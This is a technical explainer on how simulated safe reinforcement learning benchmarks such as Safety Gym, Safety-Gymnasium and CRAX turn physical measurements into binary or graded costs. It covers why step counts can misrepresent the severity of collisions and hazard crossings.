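# Binary and severity-graded costs in simulated safety tasks for reinforcement learning

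## How a simulated safety task measures unsafe behaviour

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns a task by trial and error while avoiding harmful behaviour. Researchers mostly develop and compare its methods in simulation, where a virtual robot must do a job without touching certain objects or entering certain areas. The simulator records unsafe behaviour as a number called the cost. In the best-known tasks, the cost is one for each time step in which the robot does something unsafe and zero otherwise, so a robot that brushes an obstacle gets the same cost as one that rams it. Researchers call this an indicator cost, or binary cost. A graded cost can take many values, depending, for example, on how fast the robot was moving or how far it had gone into a forbidden area.

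### A robot, a goal and some hazards

In an example task, a small robot moves across a flat floor in a physics simulator. One green circle on the floor is the goal, and several other circles are hazards that the robot should stay out of. At each short time step, the agent, which is the program controlling the robot, receives sensor readings and chooses how hard to drive forwards or backwards and how sharply to turn. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. The simulator then returns a reward, with a small amount for progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. Once the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves elsewhere and the episode continues. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

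That reward does not penalise driving through a hazard, and the straight line to the goal often crosses one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the paths of two agents on a similar task in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated safety tasks. The agent trained on reward alone drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. The other, trained with a limit on its cost, went round most of the hazards and still reached 31.

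Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard. First, a designer who knows how safe the robot should be can't work out in advance which penalty will make it that safe. With a small penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with a severe one it may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy may allow plenty of unsafe behaviour during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a collision takes 100 off the reward but an agent may still collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere.

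Safe reinforcement learning usually separates reward, which measures how well the robot does its job, from cost, which records unsafe behaviour. The designer sets a limit on the cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that will

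maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) = E[Σₜ rₜ] and C(π) = E[Σₜ cₜ].

The reward and cost at time step t are rₜ and cₜ, and the sums run over the steps of an episode. E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. Episodes differ because starting layouts vary and the policy may choose actions partly at random. d is the cost limit, which a person has to choose. Many papers discount future rewards and costs by multiplying the terms for step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below one. Ray and colleagues used undiscounted sums in their experiments, so if every cₜ is either one or zero, C(π) is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode.

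A CMDP can use a cost of 0.3 or 70 as well as zero or one, so whoever builds the task decides whether the cost is binary. The limit applies to the average total cost per episode. With a binary cost, a policy that takes no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25. Researchers have studied stricter requirements, such as a limit on the probability of a high total or a separate limit for each state, but Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit on the expected total as the most widely adopted form.

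To train an agent under such a limit, researchers most often use a Lagrangian method, which penalises cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where d is the limit and the multiplier λ is never negative. At intervals the algorithm measures the current average cost total and replaces λ with λ + η(C(π) − d), or with zero if that is negative; η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, and the robot currently averages 60 unsafe steps an episode. The update raises λ by 0.35, which increases the penalty for each unsafe step. If the average later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 at each update and reward gains weight again. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the company's announcement of the tasks that Ray and colleagues had built, explains the method through a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each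 collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate rather than a fixed fine, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

### Safety Gym

The common set-up comes from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Ray and colleagues were concerned that a robot learning by trial and error around people might injure them. They modelled their tasks loosely on safety problems in robotics and said that the tasks were not exact simulations. The suite has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target. Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty, which makes 27 environments. The nine at the lowest level contain nothing unsafe and test ordinary learning. The other 18 carry a constraint.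 The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route.

Five kinds of unsafe element can appear.

| Element | What it is | What brings a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Circles on the ground with no physical substance | Entering one |
| Vases | Small blocks that stand for fragile objects | Touching or moving one |
| Pillars | Rigid, immovable obstacles | Touching one |
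| Buttons | Several buttons, only one of them correct at a given moment | Pressing a wrong one |
| Gremlins | Objects that move about the floor | Touching one |

Safety Gym uses "hazard" only for a forbidden area. The term "hazard contact" is broader and covers entering any forbidden area or touching any forbidden object.

Hazards don't obstruct the robot, vases move when pushed, pillars stay fixed, and gremlins may be moving fast when the robot meets them, but the default cost is the same for all of them. For each element, cₜ = 1 if the robot interacts unsafely with it in that step, and cₜ = 0 otherwise. The software also reports a combined cost, which can be either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that equals one if any of them is above zero. All 18 constrained environments use the combined indicator, so a robot that stands in a hazard while pushing a vase gets a cost of one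 for that step, the same as if it had done only one of those things.

The designer also decides which contacts incur a cost. The easier constrained version of the goal task contains a single vase, and hitting it incurs no cost. In the harder version, hitting a vase incurs a cost of one, although the collision is physically the same.

### Three measures and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements, to be taken throughout training:

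- The average episode return is the sum of rewards in an episode, averaged over episodes. It estimates R(π).
- The average episode cost total is the sum of costs in an episode, averaged in the same way. It estimates C(π), the quantity under the limit.
- The cost rate, written ρ, is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of time steps since training began.

The cost limit was 25 per episode, and every episode lasted 1,000 steps. An agent exactly at the limit therefore does something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, and a training run whose average episode kept to the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The Point and Car robots trained for ten million steps, so a run at that rate still includes 250,000 unsafe steps.

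The first two measurements, taken at the end of training, describe the finished policy. The cost rate covers the training before that point, which matters for Lagrangian methods because the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, tends to lag behind the policy's behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the lag to the update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past overshoots, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and starts to fall only once the cost is below it. In one of their runs with the four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They damped the oscillations by adding terms to the update that respond to the present size of the overshoot and how fast it is changing. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*,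 still describe the same cycle, in which the policy comes within the limit, the multiplier falls, and the policy then favours reward and exceeds the limit again.

Cost rate does not show such swings. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run with violent oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. They still favoured cost rate over measures that add up only the cost above the limit because, they argued, an unsafe step carries risk even if the episode stays within its allowance. Tomilin and colleagues instead reported the average excess over the limit during training. On a task in which a humanoid robot must run without going too fast, three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the limit at some point in training, but results for the final policy alone would not show this because all four finished within the limit.

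Ray and colleagues suggested a two-part rule for comparing agents, while allowing that other rules might suit other situations. First, any agent over the cost limit is worse than any agent within it, whatever their returns. Second, between two agents within the limit that have trained for equally long, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The rule does not rank two such agents if one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

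Under the first part of the rule, an agent that averages 26 unsafe steps and does its job very well ranks below one that averages 24 and barely moves. The rule rests partly on the view that lowering the cost beyond a certain point no longer makes a system usefully safer. It also decided the main comparison in the original experiments. The baseline agent ignored cost and was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned 24% of the baseline's return, and its excess over the cost limit was 2.6% of the baseline's. Constrained policy optimisation, which works out a new penalty at every update, earned 78% of the return, but its excess was 59% of the baseline's. Ray and colleagues judged that it performed poorly despite its higher return, because it failed to keep to the limit in nearly all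 the environments.

### The set-up since 2019

Much of this arrangement is still in use. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on newer software, keeping its three robots, three tasks and unsafe elements and adding many more. They tested their algorithms with the same limit of 25. They also used indicator costs for things other than contact. In one task with a pair of robot hands, the cost is one whenever a certain finger joint bends more than ten degrees to either side. In the running tasks, the cost is one whenever the robot exceeds a set speed and zero otherwise, according to the suite's documentation page *Safe Velocity*.

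Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, meaning tasks where actions are quantities such as force or steering angle. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of its tasks, again with a limit of 25. CRAX counts a policy as safe when its total cost stays below 25, but that total is not always a count of unsafe steps. Touching a solid obstacle adds a fixed cost, while stepping into a forbidden patch of ground adds a cost that grows with how far inside the foot lands.

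In Safety Gym, the total cost is always a count of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues defended adding costs up by saying that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". With an indicator cost, this can only be right if unsafe steps are, on average, about equally bad. That may well be close enough to the truth for comparing two algorithms on the same task. It is much less obvious for injuries to people, which Ray and colleagues gave as their reason for the work, because injuries differ in severity, meaning how bad the consequences of an unsafe event are. A step in which the robot's edge crosses a painted circle adds one to the total, and so does a step in which it runs into a moving object at full speed, so the total does not show how severe the contacts were.

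## How physical measurements become a zero or a one

Safety Gym often measures how deep the robot went into a forbidden area, or how fast an object was moving, and then replaces that measurement with a one. A single setting, on by default, controls this replacement. When it is off, some unsafe events have a graded cost and others still have a fixed one.

### Safety Gym's default settings

The settings are near the top of *engine.py*, the source file that builds the tasks. A designer chooses which constraints apply and can change the cost assigned to each.

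Vases have three cost settings. Touching a vase costs 1 per step. A moving vase adds a cost at each step equal to its speed in metres per second, so a vase sliding at half a metre per second adds 0.5. The third setting is a cost per step for each metre a vase has been displaced from its starting point, and it is zero by default.

Pillars, gremlins and wrong buttons have a contact cost of 1. Hazards also have a cost of 1, with a default radius of 0.3 metres, but the formula that uses this cost depends on depth inside the hazard. The comment beside the hazard cost suggests a fixed amount, because it describes the value as the cost per step for violating the constraint.

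The constrain_indicator setting turns all these amounts into zeros and ones. It is true by default, and according to the comment beside it, all costs are then "either 1 or 0 for a given step".

A binary cost makes the exact cut-off important. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Safety Gym, models contacts as slightly soft, so a vase sinks a little way into the floor, by an amount that varies over time. To keep this from counting as movement, the software ignores vase speeds below 0.0001 metres per second and displacements of up to a millimetre. Such movements would add little to a graded cost, since a speed of 0.00005 metres per second would add only 0.00005. Without the threshold, a binary cost would be 1 for the same jitter, the same as if the robot had knocked the vase across the floor.

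### From measurement to cost

The developer zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published a complete copy of the file along with the code for a training algorithm. The copy includes changes that speed up training, but its cost settings match OpenAI's. In each time step, the cost routine does the following for whichever constraints are on:

1. It goes through the physics engine's list of current contacts. For each contact between the robot and a vase, pillar, gremlin or wrong button, it adds the contact cost for that element.
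2. If the displacement cost is above zero, it multiplies that cost by each vase's distance from its starting place and adds the result.
3. It multiplies each vase's speed by the speed cost and adds the result.
4. For each hazard that the robot is inside, it adds an amount that depends on depth.
5. It sums all these amounts into a total.
6. If constrain_indicator is on, it replaces every separate cost, and the total, with one if the number is above zero and with zero otherwise.

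The hazard formula in the fourth step is

cost = k × (r − x),

where k is the hazard cost from the settings, r is the hazard's radius and x is the distance from the robot to the hazard's centre. With the default values, k is 1 and r is 0.3 metres. A robot one centimetre inside the circle is 0.29 metres from the centre, so the formula gives 0.01. At the centre it gives 0.3, which is thirty times as much. The last step of the routine turns both into one.

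The distance x is measured from a single point on the robot, its recorded position, so the robot can overlap the edge of a hazard slightly before the cost begins.

Costs for hitting vases are converted similarly. If the robot touches a vase once and sets it moving at 0.2 metres per second, the contact adds 1 and the speed adds 0.2, for a total of 1.2. If the robot hits the vase hard enough to send it off at 2 metres per second, the total is 3, but both totals become one.

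Some of the difference can reappear in later steps, because the speed cost applies to any moving vase, even if the robot is no longer touching it. A vase that slides for ten steps after a hard knock costs one in each step, while a vase that stops at once costs one in total. A more violent contact may therefore cost more, but only because its effects last longer. This does not happen with pillars, which can't move, or gremlins, which have no speed cost.

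The routine adds up the separate costs before applying the indicator, so the combined cost is one whether the robot touches one kind of unsafe element or several in a step. The indicator also converts each separate cost to zero or one, so these costs show which kinds the robot touched but not how many of each.

Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to the company's machine-learning library, includes a note to users that "every positive cost will be binarized to 1". The library then passes the agent three numbers: its progress, its binary cost and whether it has reached the goal. An algorithm that learns from those three numbers cannot recover the depth of entry or the speed of the vase from the cost.

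A comment in the routine describes the last step as an option to "remove shaping from reward functions". Shaping means adding a denser signal to help an agent learn. The wording suggests that the programmers saw the graded amounts as a training aid that designers could switch off, rather than a record of how much harm the robot did.

### What the routine never measures

Even with constrain_indicator off, the cost would not measure severity well, because the routine measures a magnitude only for hazards and for the movement of vases. For pillars, gremlins and buttons, it adds a fixed amount when there is a contact, regardless of the force of the contact or the robot's speed on arrival. Touching two pillars, or one pillar with two parts of the robot's body, adds 2 instead of 1.

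The amounts are also on different scales. By default, one metre of depth in a hazard adds the same cost as one metre per second of vase speed or one contact with a pillar. Being at the centre of a hazard with a 0.3-metre radius therefore adds a cost of 0.3, less than a third of the cost of the lightest touch on a pillar. Nothing in the file suggests that anyone chose these ratios by comparing how bad the events are. To make the sum reflect severity, a designer would have to choose new ratios and also measure how hard the robot hits things.

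Timing causes another gap because the physics engine takes ten small steps for every time step of the agent, and the routine checks for contacts only after the tenth. If the robot hits a pillar and bounces off between two checks, the collision gets a cost of zero, however hard it was. A robot that leans on the pillar for 50 agent time steps gets a total cost of 50.

For about ten steps after the robot presses the correct button, it cannot sense where the buttons are, and pressing a wrong one incurs a cost of zero. The same physical contact can therefore incur a cost of one at one moment and zero a moment later. The exemption seems reasonable, since the robot has no sensor information about the buttons during those steps.

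### The near-miss cost that does nothing

The settings in *engine.py* also include a cost of 1 for coming within 0.2 metres of a gremlin, the same as for touching one. Someone who read only the settings could conclude that Safety Gym penalises near-misses.

The routine in zifanwu's copy never uses either gremlin-distance number, and gremlins add a cost only on contact. Horizon Robotics' list of cost types from OpenAI's code has no entry for gremlin distance either. A robot that passes a centimetre from a moving gremlin therefore gets a cost of zero, the same as one on the far side of the floor.

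If the setting did work, the default values would create the opposite problem. A robot 19 centimetres from a gremlin would get the same cost of one as a robot that hit it. With constrain_indicator on, this would be true for any positive values of the two costs.

### Safety-Gymnasium keeps the switch

Safety-Gymnasium, the newer suite, calculates costs in much the same way. Its documentation gives the same formula for hazards, which multiplies the cost setting by the radius minus the distance to the centre. Contact with a pillar or a wrong button adds a fixed amount. Safety-Gymnasium also has two kinds of wall that Safety Gym's cost settings lack. Crossing the boundary walls of a circling task or touching the fixed walls of some visual tasks adds a cost of 1. Each object calculates its own cost, and the task combines the results. The documentation for the code that does this, *BaseTask*, still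 lists constrain_indicator as true by default.

In the suite's running tasks, the cost depends on the robot's speed. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes a binary cost, set by comparing that speed with a threshold. The main text of the paper by Ji and colleagues instead describes the cost as the speed over the ground itself, calculated as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocities along the two horizontal axes, √(vₓ² + vᵧ²), which would make the cost rise as the robot ran faster. The paper seems to leave out the comparison with a threshold.

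The published costs are counts of steps above the speed threshold, which fits the documentation. The threshold for the four-legged Ant robot is 2.62 metres per second, half the top speed of an Ant trained without a constraint. If the cost were the speed itself, an unconstrained Ant could total about 5,200 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Ji and colleagues report a total of 944, and none of the totals for their running tasks is above 1,000.

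The choice of threshold strongly affects which movements count as unsafe. The developers set each threshold at 50% of the highest speed that an agent reached after training with PPO for a million steps. The threshold therefore depends on how well PPO performed, not on the speed at which a robot would hurt someone. In the second version of the tasks, the threshold for the humanoid robot fell from 2.35 to 1.41 metres per second, while the threshold for the one-legged Hopper rose from 0.37 to 0.74. As a result, a humanoid running at 2 metres per second went from safe to unsafe, and a Hopper moving at 0.5 metres per second went from unsafe to safe.

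### Binary and graded costs in CRAX

CRAX mixes the two kinds of cost, sometimes within one task. In the goal and push tasks, solid obstacles have a fixed cost, but for a round area that the robot can pass through, Tomilin and colleagues set the cost at

c × max(0, 1 − x/r),

where c is a constant, x is again the distance to the centre and r is the radius. This measures depth as a fraction of the radius. With c equal to 1 and a radius of 0.3 metres, a robot one centimetre inside gets a cost of 0.033, and a robot at the centre gets 1. In Safety Gym's formula, the centre of a large hazard costs more than the centre of a small one. In CRAX they cost the same.

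In a square area, by contrast, the robot gets the full fixed cost anywhere inside. The hardest level of the goal task contains both round and square areas, and whether a shallow entry gets a lower cost than a deep one depends only on the area's shape.

In the pathway task, a two-legged robot has to place its feet between forbidden patches. The cost is the square of the foot's relative depth in a patch, again multiplied by a constant. A foot that lands halfway between the edge and the centre gets a quarter of the maximum cost, and one that lands a tenth of the way in gets a hundredth. Falling over adds a fixed amount.

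The height task simulates a low ceiling, and the cost rises linearly with a humanoid robot's height above the permitted limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the cost increases smoothly to encourage the robot to crouch. The smooth increase is therefore meant to aid learning, and they do not suggest that a robot ten centimetres above the limit would do ten times as much damage as one a centimetre above it.

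For running, CRAX applies a fixed cost above the speed limit by default, but it can instead apply a cost proportional to the excess speed. At the easiest level, the limits match the current Safety-Gymnasium thresholds. For the Ant, with a limit of 2.62 metres per second, the default cost per step is the same at 2.72 and 5.24 metres per second, whereas the proportional cost is about 26 times as high at the faster speed.

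| Suite and task | What it measures | What it charges per step | Does severity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, running | Speed | 1 above the threshold | No |
| CRAX, running (default) | Speed | A fixed cost above the limit | No |
| CRAX, goal and push: solid obstacles | Contact | A fixed cost for each obstacle | No, only the number of obstacles |
| CRAX, goal and push: round areas | Distance to the centre | A cost that rises steadily towards the centre | As depth |
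| CRAX, goal and push: square areas | Whether the robot is inside | A fixed cost for each area | No |
| CRAX, pathway | Distance from foot to centre of patch | The square of the relative depth, plus a fixed cost for falling | As depth, but not for falls |
| CRAX, height | Height of the robot | A cost that rises steadily above the limit | As excess height |
| CRAX, reach | Overlap between a robot arm and forbidden areas | A fixed cost for each area | No, only the number of areas |
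| CRAX, lift | Forbidden feet touching the floor | A fixed cost for each foot | No, only the number of feet |

Where the table shows that a cost keeps any of the physical measurement, that measurement is a distance. None of these tasks has a cost that depends on the force of an impact. The reach and lift tasks can produce several cost values, but only because the suite adds up zero-or-one indicators.

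Some software lets users choose between binary and graded costs. *Cost Function*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning toolkit, describes binary costs as common but not required, and gives an example of a graded cost in which a collision adds 10. The toolkit's cost function receives labels such as "collision" rather than physical quantities, so a yes-or-no decision has already been made before anyone assigns a cost. A cost of 10 can make a collision count for more than some other event, but every collision with that label adds the same 10. By convention, the parts of the toolkit that deal with the probability of a violation count any cost above 0.5 as a violation, so they treat costs of 0.6 and 10 the same.

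## What an indicator cost cannot tell apart

An indicator cost compares a measured quantity, such as depth, speed or force, with a threshold. Two steps on the same side of the threshold get the same cost, however different the measurements are.

### Different contacts, same cost

When the threshold is set at contact, a graze and a crash receive the same cost per step. In Safety Gym, so do entering a painted circle and hitting a pillar. The combined indicator can also favour doing two unsafe things at once. A robot that crosses a hazard and knocks over a vase gets a lower total cost if it hits the vase during the crossing rather than afterwards.

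Speed limits work the same way. Ji and colleagues define the running cost as one when speed exceeds the limit, but they state this comparison in an appendix and omit it from the main text. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also use a binary cost for leaving a permitted region, so a robot one centimetre outside gets the same cost as one a metre outside.

Research on self-driving cars has the same problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen works that subtract a fixed penalty for any collision. They object that a minor bump at low speed then counts the same as hitting pedestrians at high speed. Some designers set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles, but these penalties still don't depend on how hard the car hits them.

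### Near-misses and the position of the threshold

When the threshold is set at contact, a near-miss has a cost of zero. Abouelazm and colleagues make this point about driving, where a near-collision gets the same score as a safer trajectory under a fixed collision penalty.

A collision rate doesn't show how much room an agent leaves around obstacles, and that room matters when conditions change. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that had to steer past pillars. One group had a penalty for collisions but no reward term for keeping clear of the pillars. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0% with obstacles of the size used in training. But the average clearance was only 17.3 millimetres, and just 3 of the 10 training runs produced a clearance above 20 millimetres. With the largest obstacles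 tested, only 2 of the 10 runs still succeeded safely at least half the time. When the reward included a term that pushed the agent away from the pillars, all 30 runs met both thresholds.

A designer can instead move the threshold outwards, so that coming close also has a cost of one. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a large language model wrote cost functions that deliberately labelled some safe situations as unsafe. On one Safety-Gymnasium task, the researchers wanted 10% to 30% of the safe samples labelled as unsafe, but the first version labelled 2%. The next version gave a cost of one to any robot within about 0.60 metres of a hazard or 0.75 metres of a pillar, and labelled 40%. Under that function, a robot 0.70 metres from a pillar has the same cost as one touching it.

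Neither threshold alone can place a near-miss between a safe pass and a collision, but two thresholds could. A CMDP allows several costs, so a designer could give near-misses and contacts separate indicators and limits. Adding more thresholds would bring the result closer to a graded cost.

### Whether, how long and how badly

Three different facts about an episode are easy to confuse: whether the robot made any hazard contact, how long the contact lasted, and how bad it was. The total of a binary cost depends on the first two. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

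E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1].

With an indicator cost, the average total per episode equals the probability of any contact times the average number of unsafe steps in episodes with contact, so it does not measure how severe the contacts are.

Very different policies can have the same average total cost per episode. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy that spends 25 steps in contact in every episode averages 25. So does a policy that avoids contact in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in contact. The probability that an episode includes any contact is 100% under the first policy and 2.5% under the second.

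If the episode ends at the first contact, N can only be zero or one, and the average total equals the probability of contact. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses this arrangement for a car on a simulated highway and for a robot arm that must keep its tip out of a spherical region. The software cuts each recording at the first unsafe step and labels that recording one, while recordings without a violation get zero. The label is the same whether the arm drifts or swings into the sphere.

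This equality holds only if the total is undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a first contact at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the total instead of 1.

*ROSARL* (2023) includes both arrangements for the same Safety Gym task. In the first version, the episode ends when the agent hits a hazard. In the second, it always runs for 1,000 steps. The comparison methods had a cost limit of 25 in both. That limit rules out nothing in the first version, because an episode's total cost cannot exceed one. In the second, it allows an average of 25 steps inside hazards per episode.

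A limit on the average total still bounds the probability of contact. Every episode with a contact has a total of at least one, so if the average total is at most δ, the probability of any contact is also at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to define a cost. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Requiring the average total cost to be zero or less is then the same as requiring an average of at most δ unsafe steps per episode. With discounting, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ).

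If each step of contact has a cost of 1, a policy that meets a limit on the average total cost per episode also meets that limit on the probability of contact, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose that a robot makes contact in one episode out of 100 and the contact lasts 50 steps. The probability of contact is 0.01, but the average total is 0.5. This policy meets a limit of 0.01 on the probability but exceeds the same limit on the average total.

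### A robot crossing a hazard

Counting unsafe steps can make a faster crossing of a hazard look safer. Suppose a robot drives straight through the centre of a circular hazard 0.6 metres across, and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot spends about 60 steps inside. At 2 metres per second, it spends about 15. The faster crossing has a quarter of the binary cost, but the robot has 16 times as much kinetic energy.

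Grading the cost by depth does not fix this. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's goal tasks as proportional to the robot's depth in the hazard, which is the value the suite calculates before applying any indicator. On a straight path through the centre, the depths add up to about r²/(vΔt), where r is the hazard's radius, v is the robot's speed and Δt is the step length. This gives about 9 for the slow crossing and 2.25 for the fast one, because both robots reach the same maximum depth but the faster one spends less time at every depth.

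Other choices of cost per step give different results.

| Cost for each step inside the hazard | Total at 0.5 m/s | Total at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 15 |
| Depth in metres | 9 | 2.25 |
| Speed in metres per second | 30 | 30 |
| Square of the speed | 15 | 60 |

With a cost proportional to speed, the two crossings have equal totals, because the higher cost per step exactly offsets the shorter stay. With squared speed, the fast crossing's total is only four times the slow one's. To recover the factor of 16, the designer would have to apply the squared speed once per crossing, for example on entry, which gives 0.25 and 4. A designer who wants a cost to reflect severity therefore has to specify when it applies as well as what it measures. If it applies at every step, the total also depends on the length of the simulator's time step, and halving that length would double every number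 in the table.

Whether the fast crossing is worse depends on what the painted circle represents. If it represents a person or a fragile object, impact speed matters a great deal. If it represents a hot or contaminated patch of floor, time inside may be the right thing to count, and crossing quickly is sensible.

### Agents that rush, and measures of duration

*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) reports this kind of behaviour in preliminary experiments. Its tasks require an agent to reach a goal while avoiding regions that it can physically pass through. An agent could keep its total cost low by going straight through a forbidden region and reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. The paper calls this the "rushed policy" and contrasts it with a cautious one that takes longer but tries harder to go round. The cautious agent might skim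 the edge of the region for about as many steps as the rushed one spends crossing it, so their total costs could be similar.

They compare numbers of steps, not speeds or forces. Their comparison is evidence that an agent can get a low count by dashing straight through a hazard. The claim that the agent would also hit harder comes from the physics of the crossing example, not from their experiments.

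To deal with rushing, Li and Zitnik divided the number of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. If the rushed agent spends 15 of 75 steps in the region and the cautious one spends 15 of 300, they score 20% and 5%. This favours the cautious agent, but speed itself is still not penalised. On a three-metre path with 0.6 metres inside a hazard, an agent moving at a steady 0.5 metres per second spends 60 of 300 steps inside, and one moving at a steady 2 metres per second spends 15 of 75. Both score 20%, the fraction of the path that lies in the hazard.

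Dividing unsafe steps by episode length can also hide an improvement. In one of Li and Zitnik's tasks, the agent switches genes on and off to move a simulated cell from one state to another. In one example, the cell started in a state the agent had been told to avoid. The instruction cut the time spent there by 40%, from five steps to three, but the episode also became shorter, so the unsafe fraction fell only from five sixths to three quarters.

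In Safety Gym, dividing by length does not change the ranking, since every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The fixed length also changes the effect of rushing. When the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears, so a faster robot makes more trips. If a fifth of its route lies inside hazards, it spends about 200 steps inside them at any steady speed. Doubling the speed therefore roughly doubles the number of goals and increases the reward, while the total cost stays the same. This calculation assumes an idealised robot, and a real policy would also have to slow down and turn.

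Another measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode. This run's length is divided by the episode's length, and EMCC is the highest result in each batch of training episodes. The rationale is that staying in an unsafe state for a long time does more harm than a few occasional violations.

EMCC distinguishes episodes that have the same simple count. In a 1,000-step episode, 60 consecutive steps in a hazard score 0.06, while 60 separate single-step contacts score 0.001. But EMCC also scores the slow crossing higher (0.06) than the fast one (0.015), and a robot that hits a pillar hard and bounces off within one step gets the lowest score above zero. EMCC can therefore indicate severity when harm builds up over time, but it may give the worst collisions the lowest scores.

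### Choosing between three routes

Crossing a hazard faster lowers a binary cost by shortening the contact. Even when each contact counts once, the cost can favour the more dangerous policy. Suppose an episode ends at the first contact, the limit on the average cost is 0.10, and a robot can take one of three routes.

| Route | Chance of contact | Speed at contact | Return | Average binary cost | Average squared speed |
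|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.3 m/s | 10 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| B | 10% | 3 m/s | 11 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| C | 5% | 3 m/s | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last column multiplies the chance of contact by the square of the speed, so an episode without contact counts as zero. Squared speed is a rough stand-in for severity because a given robot's kinetic energy is proportional to it. Estimating injury would require an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of injury at each impact speed.

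All three routes meet the limit on the binary cost, and B has the highest return, so an agent that solves the constrained problem chooses B. Contacts on B are as likely as those on route A but carry 100 times the energy. The agent gains one unit of return by moving faster, without breaking any rule or exploiting a bug, and the binary cost does not penalize the extra energy.

Route C has the same return as Route A and half its binary cost, but it is 50 times worse when measured by squared speed. Judged by binary cost, C therefore appears safer than A, which is a problem even for someone who cares only about safety.

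That factor depends on the choice of severity measure. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a collision penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. The constant gives even a very slow collision a substantial penalty. With speeds in metres per second, the average is 0.059 for A and 0.475 for C, so C is about eight times worse rather than 50 times. The ranking is less sensitive to the choice of measure, because C is worse than A whenever a contact at 3 metres per second is more than twice as bad as one at 0.3.

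### When equal costs mean equal risk

The claim by Ray and colleagues that equal sums of costs usually mean equal safety risk depends on how much harm each unsafe step does. For a policy π,

expected harm = C(π) × h(π),

where C(π) is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode and h(π) is the average harm per unsafe step. Two policies with the same binary cost are equally harmful only if h(π) is also the same for both.

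That condition holds when each unsafe step carries the same independent chance of the same bad outcome. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023), for example, uses a version of Safety Gym's goal task in which each step inside a hazard has a fixed chance of a penalty, 5% in one layout and 3% in another. At 5%, a 60-step crossing averages three penalties and a 15-step crossing averages 0.75, so the faster robot is safer.

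*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) has a similar example on a grid. A car can take a shortcut through a hazard belt twelve cells deep, with a 1.2% chance of crashing in each cell. The probability of a crash is 1 − (1 − 0.012)¹², or about 13.5%. Adding the twelve probabilities gives 14.4%, which is slightly too high because the car can crash only once. The number of hazard cells crossed is a good measure of risk here because the way the car drives does not affect how dangerous each cell is.

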